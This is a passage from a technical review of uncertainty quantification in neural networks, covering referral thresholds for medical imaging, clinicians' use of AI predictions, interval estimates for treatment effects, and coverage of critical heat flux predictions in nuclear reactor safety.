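The size of the uncertainty scores matters once a clinic turns the ranking into a fixed cut-off. If a new camera doubled every score, the order would stay the same, but far more scans would exceed the old cut-off. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set the cut-off from data. Its dropout network checks the outlines of organs drawn on scans before radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The researchers sort validation cases from most to least certain and track the running share of faulty outlines that the network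 detects, which is its sensitivity. If the clinic wants 98% sensitivity, the cut-off is the uncertainty at which this share first drops below 98%. A clinician reviews any outline with higher uncertainty, even if the network classified it as correct. A hospital can repeat the procedure as new cases accumulate. The network classified 93.9% of outlines correctly, but the faulty ones were artificial, made by shifting or distorting correct outlines by about two pixels, and real mistakes may be harder or easier to detect.

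### Results from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test, *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to elaborate methods. It used more than 242,000 photographs from 32 data sets, covering diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, to measure how many images a network could diagnose by itself while keeping its error rate at 5%.

For glaucoma, the general-purpose image network could keep 44% of images when it ranked them by its ordinary output, and 61% with test-time augmentation. This method runs the network on 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph. Ranking by the standard deviation across an ensemble allowed it to keep only 17%. For diabetic retinopathy, no method could keep more than 6% with any of the three networks, so a clinic that required a 5% error rate would have to refer at least 94% of patients.

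The ensemble's standard deviation ranked errors worse than the ordinary output did in all nine combinations of disease and network. This is nearly the reverse of what Leibig and colleagues found with dropout, but the comparison is limited because Jebeli and colleagues froze the networks' pretrained layers and trained only the last one. The ensemble members therefore shared almost all their weights, and their predictions could differ little. The frozen layers may also explain part of the poor result for retinopathy, where the AUROC was only about 0.8. The benchmark didn't include a mean-field network.

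The study by Jebeli and colleagues showed again that one measure of quality can worsen while others improve. For macular degeneration, augmentation lowered the AUROC of a network pretrained on retinal images from 0.883 to 0.810. Yet its calibration error fell from 0.276 to 0.173, and the share of images it could keep at a 5% error rate rose from 0.3% to 39%. Conformal prediction brought coverage to between 86% and 95%, against a target of 90%. But with only two possible diagnoses, a prediction set that contains both is always correct, and a clinic would have to refer those patients. They didn't systematically measure how often that happened, so the coverage figures don't show how large the doctors' workload would be.

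A variational network can also look safer because it calls more eyes diseased. Ramalingam, Riaz and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, found that their variational model was more conservative in its diagnoses and rejected the uncertain ones, which made it more reliable on fewer patients. But lowering the probability threshold at which an ordinary network reports disease also makes it more cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) argues that fewer missed cases therefore don't prove that the Bayesian part was necessary, so it compares its models with ordinary ones over a range of thresholds. *RetinaGuard* (2026) similarly compares uncertainty with other evidence, such as image quality, at equal referral rates.

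The referral rule can matter as much as the uncertainty estimate. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, argues that a well-calibrated model with a poor rule can do worse than a less calibrated one with a good rule. One rule it considers sets a separate threshold for each image, based on how uncertainty is distributed within it.

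### Whether doctors decide better when they see the uncertainty

A referral curve measures the network's performance only on the cases it doesn't refer to a doctor. It doesn't account for the mistakes doctors make on the referred cases, or for how seeing the network's prediction first might affect their judgment.

Seeing a wrong opinion can make a doctor less accurate. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged throat disease before and after reviewing a model's output. When the model was right, their accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0%. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 38.6% to 29.9%. Over all 800 assessments, accuracy rose from about 50% to 57%. If a perfect uncertainty measure had led the clinicians to ignore every wrong output, they would have reached about 60%. This would have added only three percentage points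 to the seven gained from the model, and a real measure would add less.

Doctors may also be bad at combining a stated probability with their own judgement. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. As *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recounts, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also neglected the overlap between its evidence and their own. Suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present beforehand, and a radiologist and an AI each arrive at 70% after seeing the same shadow. Treating these as independent evidence gives 84%, although the second estimate adds no new evidence. The experiment involved 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays, according to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data. The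 experiment tested probabilities and not intervals, but an interval would give the radiologist one more quantity to weigh.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports more encouraging results. Nine physicians reviewed AI-drawn outlines of diseased tissue with and without a display of the uncertainty. With the display, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither figure measures whether they made better decisions, and higher trust and faster reviews are improvements only if the physicians still catch the faulty outlines.

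Clinicians seem to want different help for different kinds of uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI systems that prescribe drugs, described one case of aleatoric and one of epistemic uncertainty without using those terms. In the aleatoric case, 71% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15% wanted the system to abstain. In the epistemic case, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted the system to abstain. A system can't determine which of these responses to give from a single uncertainty score, such as the entropy in the retinal benchmarks.

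Doctors can also refer uncertain cases to a machine. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026), four junior radiologists read mammograms and marked the cases they were uncertain about. The study tested two ways of using an AI system on those cases. The first let the system decide. The second took the more serious of the radiologist's and the system's opinions, which raised the AUROC from 0.830 for the radiologists alone to 0.884.

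## Estimating the effect of a treatment on one patient

An interval for a treatment's effect on one patient is harder to check than an interval for a measured outcome. The effect is the difference between two potential outcomes, $Y^1$ with treatment and $Y^0$ without it, and one of them is always missing because no patient can both receive the treatment and go without it.

Models therefore aim at the conditional average treatment effect,

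$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid X = x\big]$$

which is the average effect among patients with the same recorded characteristics $x$. Individual effects can vary around this average in ways that no data reveal. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 on average, and each potential outcome has random noise with a standard deviation of 12. If the same chance events would move both outcomes equally, the drug lowers everyone's pressure by exactly 5. If the noise in the two outcomes is independent, 95% of individual effects lie between a fall of 38 and a rise of 28. Both cases produce the same hospital records.

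### Assumptions behind an effect interval

Even the average effect depends on assumptions, which Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026), in *B-SLIM*, set out for a model of treatment effects in medicine. There must be only one version of the treatment, and one patient's treatment must not affect another patient's outcome. Among patients with the same $x$, nothing else that affects the outcome may influence who gets treated, a condition known as no unmeasured confounding. There must also be overlap, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of going without. Under these conditions,

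$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, T = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x, T = 0]$$

where $T$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. A network can estimate both averages from records, and paired weight draws then give an interval for the difference.

Confounding can make such an interval badly wrong. Suppose a disease has a mild and a severe form, and the treatment lowers the risk of death by five percentage points in both. Doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones.

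| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 4,000 patients, 10% die | 1,000 patients, 40% die | 16% die |
| Treated | 1,000 patients, 5% die | 4,000 patients, 35% die | 29% die |

If the records don't show severity, the treatment appears to raise the risk by 13 points. The 95% interval for the difference is 11.4 to 14.6 points with these 10,000 patients, and 12.8 to 13.2 with a million. Plausible weight draws must fit the same records, so they all show harm, and more data only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. To include doubt about confounding, a researcher would have to add an unknown bias to the model with its own prior, which the records alone would do little to narrow.

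All draws of the weights also share one model form. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg in half of patients and has no effect in the other half, a model with a single treatment weight estimates an effect of about 5 mmHg for everyone. With enough data, its credible interval excludes both true effects. A neural network can avoid this mistake by representing different effects for different patients, but all its draws still have the same inputs, layers and assumption about noise.

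Poor overlap is a shortage of data, so sampling the weights can reveal it. If hardly anyone over 90 received the treatment, predictions of a 92-year-old's outcome under treatment may vary widely between weight draws, even when predictions for younger patients are similar. This depends on the approximation to the posterior, and mean-field networks often fail to widen their intervals in gaps between data.

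### Withholding a recommendation

Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, used this disagreement to decide when a system should make no recommendation. The usual safeguard is to discard patients whose propensity score, their estimated probability of receiving the treatment, is close to 0 or 1. Jesson and colleagues instead calculated $V$, the variance of a patient's estimated effect across paired draws.

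If $V$ exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its recommendation and passes the case to a human. Otherwise it recommends treatment if the average effect is positive. The researchers set the threshold on the training data so that the rule would withhold a chosen share of recommendations.

All the neural networks in the study used Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 draws per patient, so none learned a weight distribution as Bayes by Backprop does. Jesson and colleagues chose dropout because it was easy to add to large networks, and they note that the rule works with other approximations. Their simplest model uses one network trained on treated patients and another trained on untreated patients. They share no weights, so pairing the draws makes no difference, and $V$ is approximately the sum of the two networks' variances.

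To show how propensity scores can mislead, they built an artificial data set in which images of handwritten digits play the part of patients.

| Digit | Training images | Treated | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6,000 | about 666 | −1 |
| 2 | about 666 | all | +1 |
| Each other odd digit | about 666 | about 333 | −1 |
| Each other even digit | about 666 | about 333 | +1 |

The twos have no overlap, so a good rule should withhold recommendations for them first. The nines are the best documented, with thousands of untreated images and twice as many treated images as most other digits. But only one in nine of their images received the treatment, so a rule based on propensity withholds recommendations for nines early and keeps making them for digits on which the model has less data.

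When one of the models withheld half its recommendations at random, its estimates of the treatment effect had a root-mean-square error of 0.30, and 1.0% of the remaining recommendations were wrong. These figures were 0.23 and 0.5% when it withheld half by propensity, and 0.04 and 0.0% when it withheld half by variance.

The other tests used real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes. One data set, IHDP, covers 747 children, 139 of them treated, from a randomised trial of home visits for infants. Its creator had removed the treated children of non-white mothers to make the treated and untreated groups differ. In a harder version, Jesson and colleagues left the children of unmarried mothers, about half the total, out of training and hid marital status from the model. Another data set, ACIC 2016, has 4,802 observations from a study of pregnant women and their children. The table gives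 the root-mean-square error of the remaining effect estimates, in the units of each simulated outcome.

| Test and share withheld | Model | Random | By propensity | By variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, 10% | Two dropout networks | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP, 10% | Bayesian trees | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| IHDP without unmarried mothers in training, 50% | Two dropout networks | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| IHDP without unmarried mothers in training, 50% | Bayesian trees | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
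| ACIC 2016, 10% | Two dropout networks | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ACIC 2016, 10% | Bayesian trees | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Withholding by variance gave the lowest error every time, including for the four other networks in the study. When unmarried mothers were missing from the training data, it also led to fewer wrong recommendations than the alternatives across the range of withholding rates. It helped the Bayesian trees too, which average many small decision trees with a prior on their shape and were the most accurate model on ACIC 2016.

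These tests check how the variances rank patients, but not whether any interval has the right width. The scoring also gives no penalty for withholding a recommendation. That is reasonable for an eye scan, because a doctor can look at the scan for the disease. But a doctor can't see a treatment's effect in advance on a patient unlike anyone treated before, so deferral may help less than these errors suggest.

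### Simulated tumours and effects over time

Hess, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation*, came closer to Bayes by Backprop by fitting a variational posterior to the weights. Their network summarises a patient's history in a hidden state that changes continuously as measurements and treatments arrive, so it can use records taken at irregular times. The weights $\omega_t$ change over time too:

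$$d\omega_t = g(\omega_t, t)\,dt + \sigma\,dB_t$$

The function $g$ is a second network that sets the drift of the weights, $B_t$ is a continuous random walk, and $\sigma$ is a constant that sets how strongly the weights fluctuate. Each draw is a whole path of weights. Because $g$ takes all the weights as input, it can make them depend on one another, whereas a mean-field Gaussian treats them as independent. Training minimises the variational free energy, as in Bayes by Backprop. A final layer outputs a mean and a variance for the patient's future outcome, so the intervals include noise as well as uncertainty about the weights.

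The main test used a mathematical model of lung cancer. Simulated patients received either weekly chemotherapy for five weeks followed by five weeks of radiotherapy, or both treatments every two weeks for ten weeks. The simulation assigned the schedules at random, which ruled out confounding. The network trained on 10,000 simulated cases, each followed for 55 days, and predicted tumour volume up to five days ahead. The simulation produced the outcome under both schedules for each of 10,000 test patients.

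The baseline was an existing network of the same general type, with Monte Carlo dropout in its final layer. Hess and colleagues plotted coverage for interval levels from 95% to 99%. The new network's intervals almost always contained at least the stated share of outcomes, while the baseline's often contained less and fell further short for longer forecasts. The baseline's intervals left out noise in the outcome, which normally makes intervals too narrow, but they were still wider than the new network's. The missing noise therefore can't be the main reason for their poor coverage, and less accurate predictions probably explain more of it.

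This coverage was for tumour volumes under a given treatment schedule. It doesn't carry over to the difference between two schedules, because the error in that difference also depends on how far the errors in the two volumes cancel. For treatment effects, Hess and colleagues tested only whether more uncertain estimates were less accurate. As they withheld the patients with the most variable predictions, the average error in the effect fell clearly for their network. For the dropout baseline, it fell little more than when patients were withheld at random.

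They also tested the method on intensive care records from MIMIC-III, predicting diastolic blood pressure an hour ahead. Coverage was close to the stated levels, while the baseline's intervals were much too narrow. With real patients, however, they could check only the outcome under the treatment actually given. In a partly simulated version, the new network's intervals contained every outcome in the test set, even at the 95% level. A 95% interval that contains every outcome is wider than it should be, though the researchers regard this caution as desirable. A larger $\sigma$ made the intervals wider, so coverage depends partly on a setting the user chooses.

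The main version of the method doesn't correct for confounding. Hess and colleagues advise care in high-stakes decisions and instead suggest routine uses, such as health apps.

### CausalBGM and its hundred data sets

Of these systems, CausalBGM's method of training its weights is the most similar to Bayes by Backprop. Liu and Wong introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling Approach for Causal Inference in Observational Studies*, and published it under the same title in 2026. It consists of three networks with mean-field Gaussian weights, trained with the reparameterisation trick and Flipout. One models the patient's recorded characteristics, one the treatment and one the outcome.

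The networks use latent features, a short list of numbers that the method infers for each patient. Some of these features influence both treatment and outcome, some influence only one, and the rest influence neither. In one set of experiments, 18 latent features replaced 117 recorded characteristics. The method assumes that the features that influence both treatment and outcome capture all the confounding, so the records must still contain the relevant information.

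To produce an interval for a new patient, the software samples three parts of the model:

| Part | How the software samples it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the three networks | From the fitted mean-field Gaussian |
| The patient's latent features | By Markov chain Monte Carlo, with 3,000 draws kept after the first 5,000 |
| Outcomes with and without treatment | From normal distributions whose mean and variance come from the outcome network |

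The number of latent features and the design of the networks stay fixed. For a yes-or-no treatment, the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the difference between the two simulated outcomes. This is an interval for one person's effect, assuming the noise in the two outcomes is independent, as in the blood pressure example. It can be wide even with no uncertainty about $\tau(x)$.

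It is less clear whether the intervals include uncertainty about the weights. As Liu and Wong describe the procedure, the software draws the weights first and then samples the latent features, but their interval formulas index only the draws of features and outcomes. If the weights stay fixed across those draws, the interval leaves out uncertainty about them. This would matter most for population averages, because averaging over patients doesn't cancel errors in the weights.

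Liu and Wong tested coverage by generating 100 data sets from the same simulation and fitting the model to each. The treatment was a dose $x$, and the target was the whole population's average response to that dose. They examined doses of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Coverage was closest to the stated levels at 1.5 and 2. They attribute the variation across doses to how many people received each dose and to the shape of the response curve, including how steep it is.

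They then looked more closely at a dose of 2, where the method had performed best. The 99% intervals contained the true average in 99 of the 100 data sets. This is a good result, though the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%. The average interval was 0.126 wide at the 99% level, 0.096 at 95% and 0.080 at 90%.

This test doesn't establish coverage for individual effects, which are the method's main selling point. For those effects, Liu and Wong report the accuracy of the estimates. CausalBGM had a lower error than seven other methods on eight of nine partly simulated data sets.

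The estimates also depended strongly on how training began. Replacing the specially prepared start with a standard random one raised the error in the dose-response curve from 0.028 to 0.095 on the data used for the coverage test, and from 0.080 to 1.221 on another data set. Intervals around one fitted solution can't reflect such a large dependence on the starting point. Liu and Wong acknowledge that variational inference can understate uncertainty, and for comparison they built a slower version that samples the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

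### Why coverage tests need simulated effects

To measure the coverage of an effect interval, a researcher needs the true effect, which is known only when the outcomes are simulated. In a partly simulated data set such as IHDP, the patients' characteristics are real, but a formula generates their outcomes with and without treatment. The data therefore keep realistic patterns among inputs such as age, income and illness.

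Whoever writes the formula also decides what is hardest to know in a hospital. They know every confounder and normally give the model all of them. The noise usually has a simple distribution, and the effect follows a curve they chose. Good coverage on these data shows that a method works if the causal assumptions hold and real effects resemble the simulated ones. Researchers can also hide a confounder on purpose, as Liu and Wong did in some experiments. This measures sensitivity to one invented kind of confounding, but not how much confounding a hospital's own records contain.

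A randomised trial can partly check a model's predicted effects against real outcomes, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Researchers can compare the model's average predicted effect in a group of patients with the difference the trial observed, although no trial can check an interval for a single patient's effect. The comparison is imprecise, especially in small groups. With 1,000 patients in each arm and a risk of death of about 30%, the observed difference has a margin of error of four percentage points. With 50 similar patients in each arm, the margin is 18 points, which is larger than many effects doctors care about.

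### Intervals rebuilt to reach their stated coverage

Some recent work gives up the idea that a distribution over a model's weights should determine the width of the interval. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference*, put a prior $\pi(\theta)$ directly on the effect $\theta$ and update it with a loss function $L$, which measures how badly a proposed effect fits the data:

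$$q(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\{-\omega\,n\,L(\theta)\}\,\pi(\theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, and $\omega$ controls how strongly the data narrow the distribution. To choose $\omega$, the researchers resample the patients many times for each candidate value, compute a 95% interval from each resample, and count how often the interval contains the original estimate. They adjust $\omega$ until this coverage is 95%.

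The method isn't a Bayesian neural network. It needs predictions of each patient's outcome and propensity score, but these can come from neural networks, trees or any other suitable model. For average effects, its most reliable version combines the predictions into one number per patient:

$$\hat Y = \hat m_1(X) - \hat m_0(X) + \left(\frac{T}{\hat e(X)} - \frac{1-T}{1-\hat e(X)}\right)\big(Y - \hat m_T(X)\big)$$

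The first two terms are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and $\hat e(X)$ is the propensity score. The last part corrects for prediction errors. A treated patient who had a 10% chance of treatment represents ten similar people, so the prediction error for that patient counts ten times. The average of $\hat Y$ is approximately right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. With a very wide prior, the calibrated interval is almost the same as an ordinary confidence interval around this average.

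Javurek and colleagues showed the benefit in 500 simulated data sets of 1,000 patients, using a deliberately wrong outcome model and a correct propensity model. Nominal 95% intervals from standard Bayesian inference had 0.6% coverage, compared with 93.2% when the outcome model was right. Intervals from the new method had 96.8% coverage with the wrong model and 93.2% with the right one. Weight draws can't reveal the failure of the standard intervals, because every draw from the standard posterior shares the same wrong form.

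Another experiment compared three versions of the method on nine simulated problems, with 50 repetitions of each. One of the problems had poor overlap.

| Information used | Coverage of 95% intervals, eight problems | Coverage with poor overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 30% to 68% | 8% |
| Propensity score only | 98% to 100% | 42% |
| Both combined | 92% to 98% | 58% |

Adjusting $\omega$ didn't solve the problem of poor overlap, and the formula shows why. If a patient had a 1% chance of treatment and received it, the correction multiplies that patient's prediction error by 100, so a few such patients can dominate the average.

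The combined version tolerates moderate errors in the outcome and propensity models. Errors of size $r$ disturb the distribution of the effect by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{n}\,r^2$, compared with $\sqrt{n}\,r$ for simpler losses. With $n = 10{,}000$ patients and $r = 0.05$, these quantities are 0.25 and 5. The theory applies to average effects and the effects for a fixed number of patient profiles, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for every possible patient at once. It also assumes no unmeasured confounding.

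Balci and colleagues changed the model itself instead of rescaling its intervals. Their model, B-SLIM, uses Bayesian trees rather than a neural network to predict how patients would fare in general, and a linear formula to describe how the treatment effect varies with their characteristics. A prior shrinks most of the formula's coefficients towards zero, so a doctor can see which characteristics matter.

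Shrinkage can create confounding even when the records contain every confounder. In the example of mild and severe disease, severity raises the risk of death by 30 points, and severe cases are 60 percentage points more common among treated patients. If a strong prior shrinks the estimated effect of severity to 15 points, the model attributes part of the missing 15 points to the treatment, which adds $0.6 \times 15 = 9$ points to the treatment's estimated effect. A treatment that lowers the risk by 5 points then appears to raise it by 4. To counter this, B-SLIM gives the trees each patient's estimated propensity score as an extra input. Bayes by Backprop can produce the same error with a narrow prior, such as the one that pulled several odds ratios towards 1 in the study of intensive care readmissions.

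Balci and colleagues warn that the coverage of Bayesian tree models' intervals for treatment effects can depend on the amount of shrinkage and on the true pattern of effects. In their simulations, B-SLIM did better than a more flexible tree model when the effects followed B-SLIM's linear formula and worse when they were strongly nonlinear. On data from the CANVAS trials of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, the two models ranked patients similarly by expected benefit.

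## Predicting overheating limits in nuclear reactors

The critical heat flux is the rate of heat flow per square metre at which boiling water suddenly becomes worse at cooling a hot surface. Engineers can measure it, so they can check a model's intervals for it directly. Cooling can worsen in two ways. In departure from nucleate boiling, a layer of steam separates the surface from water that is still mostly liquid. In dryout, the channel already contains mostly steam and droplets, and the last film of water on the surface disappears. In both cases, the metal cladding around the nuclear fuel heats up quickly and may weaken or melt.

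### Why safety needs a lower bound

Suppose a model's best estimate of the critical heat flux is 3,000 kilowatts per square metre, and the true limit is equally likely to be higher or lower. If a reactor ran at that heat flux, cooling would fail about half the time. The operator needs a lower figure that the true limit will almost certainly exceed.

In *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), a guide for its reviewers, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod will not reach its overheating limit in normal operation or foreseeable disturbances. The confidence level is needed because engineers have to estimate the limit from a finite number of experiments.

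Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft report, describe how NRC staff judge these models. For each experiment, engineers divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. If the ratios have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower bound on the ratio is

$$l = \mu - k\sigma$$

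where $k$ comes from statistical tables and falls as the number of experiments rises. The table below applies this to the estimate of 3,000, with $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.06$.

| Experiments | $k$ | Lower bound, kW/m² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 2,476 |
| 100 | 1.93 | 2,653 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 2,689 |

The 5th percentile of a Bayesian neural network's predictive draws can also serve as a lower bound. This percentile depends only on the fitted model, so drawing more weights can't establish the 95% confidence. That requires comparing the model with measurements.

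### Dryout with thousands of measurements and with nine

In *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested such networks on dryout. They used a public collection of nearly 25,000 measurements from uniformly heated vertical tubes, and kept only the dryout cases to which two standard formulas, Biasi and Bowring, both apply. This left 7,350 measurements for training and about 900 each for validation and testing. The inputs were the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the flow rate and how far below boiling the incoming water was.

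In the hybrid models, a formula gives a first estimate of the critical heat flux, and a network learns to correct it. If the formula gives 2,000 and the measurement is 2,150, the network's training target is +150. For a new case, the software adds the network's predicted correction to the formula's estimate. Furlong and colleagues also trained networks that predict the critical heat flux without a formula.

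Their Bayesian network had four layers, a standard normal prior on the weights and normal distributions for the variational posterior. They trained it for 500 passes through the data, using Flipout to reduce gradient noise. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each measurement, so its predictive draws can include measurement noise as well as uncertainty about the weights.

The researchers took 200 draws per prediction and reported the mean and standard deviation. They chose 200 through a convergence study, which finds the point where more draws barely change the reported values. At 200 draws, the simulation error of the standard deviation is about 5%. A study aimed at safety limits should also check that the lower bound has converged, because the simulation error of the 5th percentile is about twice that of the mean.

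The comparison models were an ensemble of 20 ordinary networks and a deep Gaussian process, which stacks layers of a statistical model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. In the table, "error" is the average error as a percentage of the measured value, and "spread" is the average standard deviation as a percentage of the prediction.

| Method | Error, 7,350 points | Spread, 7,350 points | Error, 9 points | Spread, 9 points |
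|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no formula | 1.9 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 23.5 |
| Ensemble with Biasi | 1.8 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Bayesian network, no formula | 2.8 | 3.8 | 89.6 | 57.8 |
| Bayesian network with Biasi | 2.8 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 12.1 |
| Deep Gaussian process, no formula | 6.3 | 2.0 | 62.9 | 9.8 |
| Deep Gaussian process with Biasi | 4.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 8.8 |

With plentiful data, the ensemble was the most accurate, but its spread was too small. If errors are normally distributed, the Biasi ensemble's spread implies an average error of only 1.0%. The actual average was 1.8%, so its nominal 95% intervals would have only about 73% coverage. The spread of the Bayesian network with Biasi implies an average error of 3.1%, slightly more than the actual 2.8%. The Bayesian network was also better calibrated according to the study's calibration curves. One likely reason the ensemble's spread was too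 small is that it measures only disagreement between networks, not noise.

Furlong and colleagues nevertheless preferred the Biasi ensemble as a candidate for reactor software, partly because its uncertainties were small. Small uncertainties are no advantage if they understate the errors, but the choice may still be right, because widening the ensemble's spread to match its errors gives 2.3%, still less than the Bayesian network's 3.9%. For a prediction of 3,000, the 5% lower bound would then be 2,886 from the ensemble and 2,808 from the Bayesian network, so the ensemble would allow more power at the same nominal safety.

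This calculation assumes normally distributed errors, but the largest errors, which a safety limit depends on, don't fit that assumption. The Biasi ensemble was off by more than 10% on about six test points and by 37.5% on the worst. If its errors were normally distributed with a spread of 2.3%, errors above 10% would occur about once in 60,000 predictions.

With nine training points, the Bayesian network without a formula predicted about 2,250 for almost every case. Its intervals were so wide that two standard deviations below the prediction was less than zero. Intervals that wide show that the predictions are unreliable, but they don't give an operator a usable limit. Adding the Biasi formula reduced the error to 9.6%, which is worse than the 6.9% from the formula alone. Adding the Bowring formula instead gave an error of 6.5%, slightly better than the 6.8% from that formula alone.

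The hybrid ensembles beat both formulas, but the Biasi version's errors were about four times as large as its spread implied. Its 20 networks were all trained on the same nine points, so their predictions could be close together and still be wrong. In a reactor, relying on intervals that are too narrow can damage fuel. The Bayesian hybrids' intervals were generally too wide, which wastes power.

The nine-point test is also easier than working with a real shortage of data, because Furlong and colleagues still used the full validation set of about 900 measurements to choose network designs. An engineer with only nine measurements would not have that validation set.

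### Coverage over the whole range of boiling

*Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione et al., 2026) uses 22,872 measurements from the same collection, spanning both dryout and departure from nucleate boiling. It compares two ways to produce intervals with a target coverage of 95%. The first corrects a trained network's intervals by conformal prediction, using 300 held-out measurements. The second trains the network to produce suitable intervals from the start.

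The study used two kinds of conformal prediction. The constant version extends the interval 302 kW/m² on either side of every prediction. The adaptive version scales the interval's width by a second network's estimate of the likely error.

Three methods learned the intervals during training. In heteroscedastic regression, the network outputs a mean and a noise level for each case. The Bayesian version does the same with a variational posterior over the weights. The quality-driven method outputs a prediction and two bounds, and adds this cost to the prediction error:

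$$L = \text{average width} + \lambda\,\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\max(0,\ 1-\alpha-c)^2$$

Here $n$ is the size of the minibatch, $c$ is the share of its measurements inside the bounds, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The width is an average over the measurements inside the bounds. If coverage is at least 95%, the penalty is zero and training narrows the intervals. If coverage falls to 90%, the penalty widens them.

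The table shows the basic version of each method. Width is the average distance from the prediction to each end of the interval, as a percentage of the prediction. Error is the root-mean-square percentage error.

| Method | Coverage, test set | Coverage, all data | Width | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant conformal | 93.1 | 95.1 | 31.4 | 10.1 |
| Adaptive conformal | 96.9 | 98.6 | 22.8 | 10.1 |
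| Heteroscedastic regression | 97.2 | 99.1 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Quality-driven | 96.0 | 97.8 | 19.2 below, 28.7 above | 10.1 |
| Bayesian heteroscedastic | 95.6 | 97.9 | 17.5 | 11.1 |

The test-set figures are the reliable ones, because 80% of the full data set was available for training. Cazzola and colleagues attribute the constant method's 93.1% coverage to its inability to adapt. But constant intervals can have the right average coverage, and with only 300 calibration points, a shortfall of two percentage points can easily happen by chance.

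The Bayesian network had the narrowest intervals and still reached 95% coverage, but sampling the weights contributed very little to this result. Its noise level averaged 8.6% of the prediction and its weight uncertainty averaged 2.2%, which combine to 8.9%. Leaving out weight uncertainty would therefore reduce the interval width only from about 17.4% to 16.9%. The researchers also selected models that reached 95% coverage on validation data, so the coverage isn't independent evidence that the variational posterior had the right width.

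Cazzola and colleagues conclude that most of the uncertainty is intrinsic to the physics. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a network's noise output also includes the effects of missing inputs and poor measurements. The Bayesian networks of Furlong and colleagues had a total spread of about 4% on dryout cases from the same collection. Those networks used the water's condition at the inlet, whereas Cazzola and colleagues used its condition at the outlet, so some of the 8.6% may come from the choice of inputs and data.

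### Good average coverage with a dangerous gap

Outlet quality is roughly the fraction of the coolant that has turned to steam at the outlet, and it is negative if the water there is still below boiling point. Departure from nucleate boiling usually occurs at low quality and dryout at high quality, with a transition between about 0.25 and 0.5.

Apart from constant conformal prediction, the methods generally gave their widest intervals, relative to the prediction, around this transition. At qualities below 0.25, the Bayesian network's interval widths were mostly 5% to 30% of the prediction. They reached 60% in the transition and were moderate above 0.5. Adaptive conformal prediction's widths stayed mostly below 50% at low quality but rose above 100% in the transition. These patterns make physical sense, but Cazzola and colleagues report coverage only for the test set and the full data, so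 they don't show whether the intervals widened enough in the transition.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 measurements come from ordinary conditions, where coverage is 99%, and 100 come from the transition, where it is 59%. The intervals miss 9 ordinary measurements and 41 in the transition, so overall coverage is exactly 95%. If half the missed measurements fall below their intervals, cooling fails below the stated lower bound in about 20% of transition cases and 0.5% of ordinary ones. If errors are normally distributed, the transition intervals would have to be 2.4 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

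Coverage may have been uneven in these results. With one version of heteroscedastic regression, the few measurements outside the intervals had low predicted values, while the intervals at high values seemed too wide. Low values correspond to conditions in which cooling fails at the smallest heat loads.

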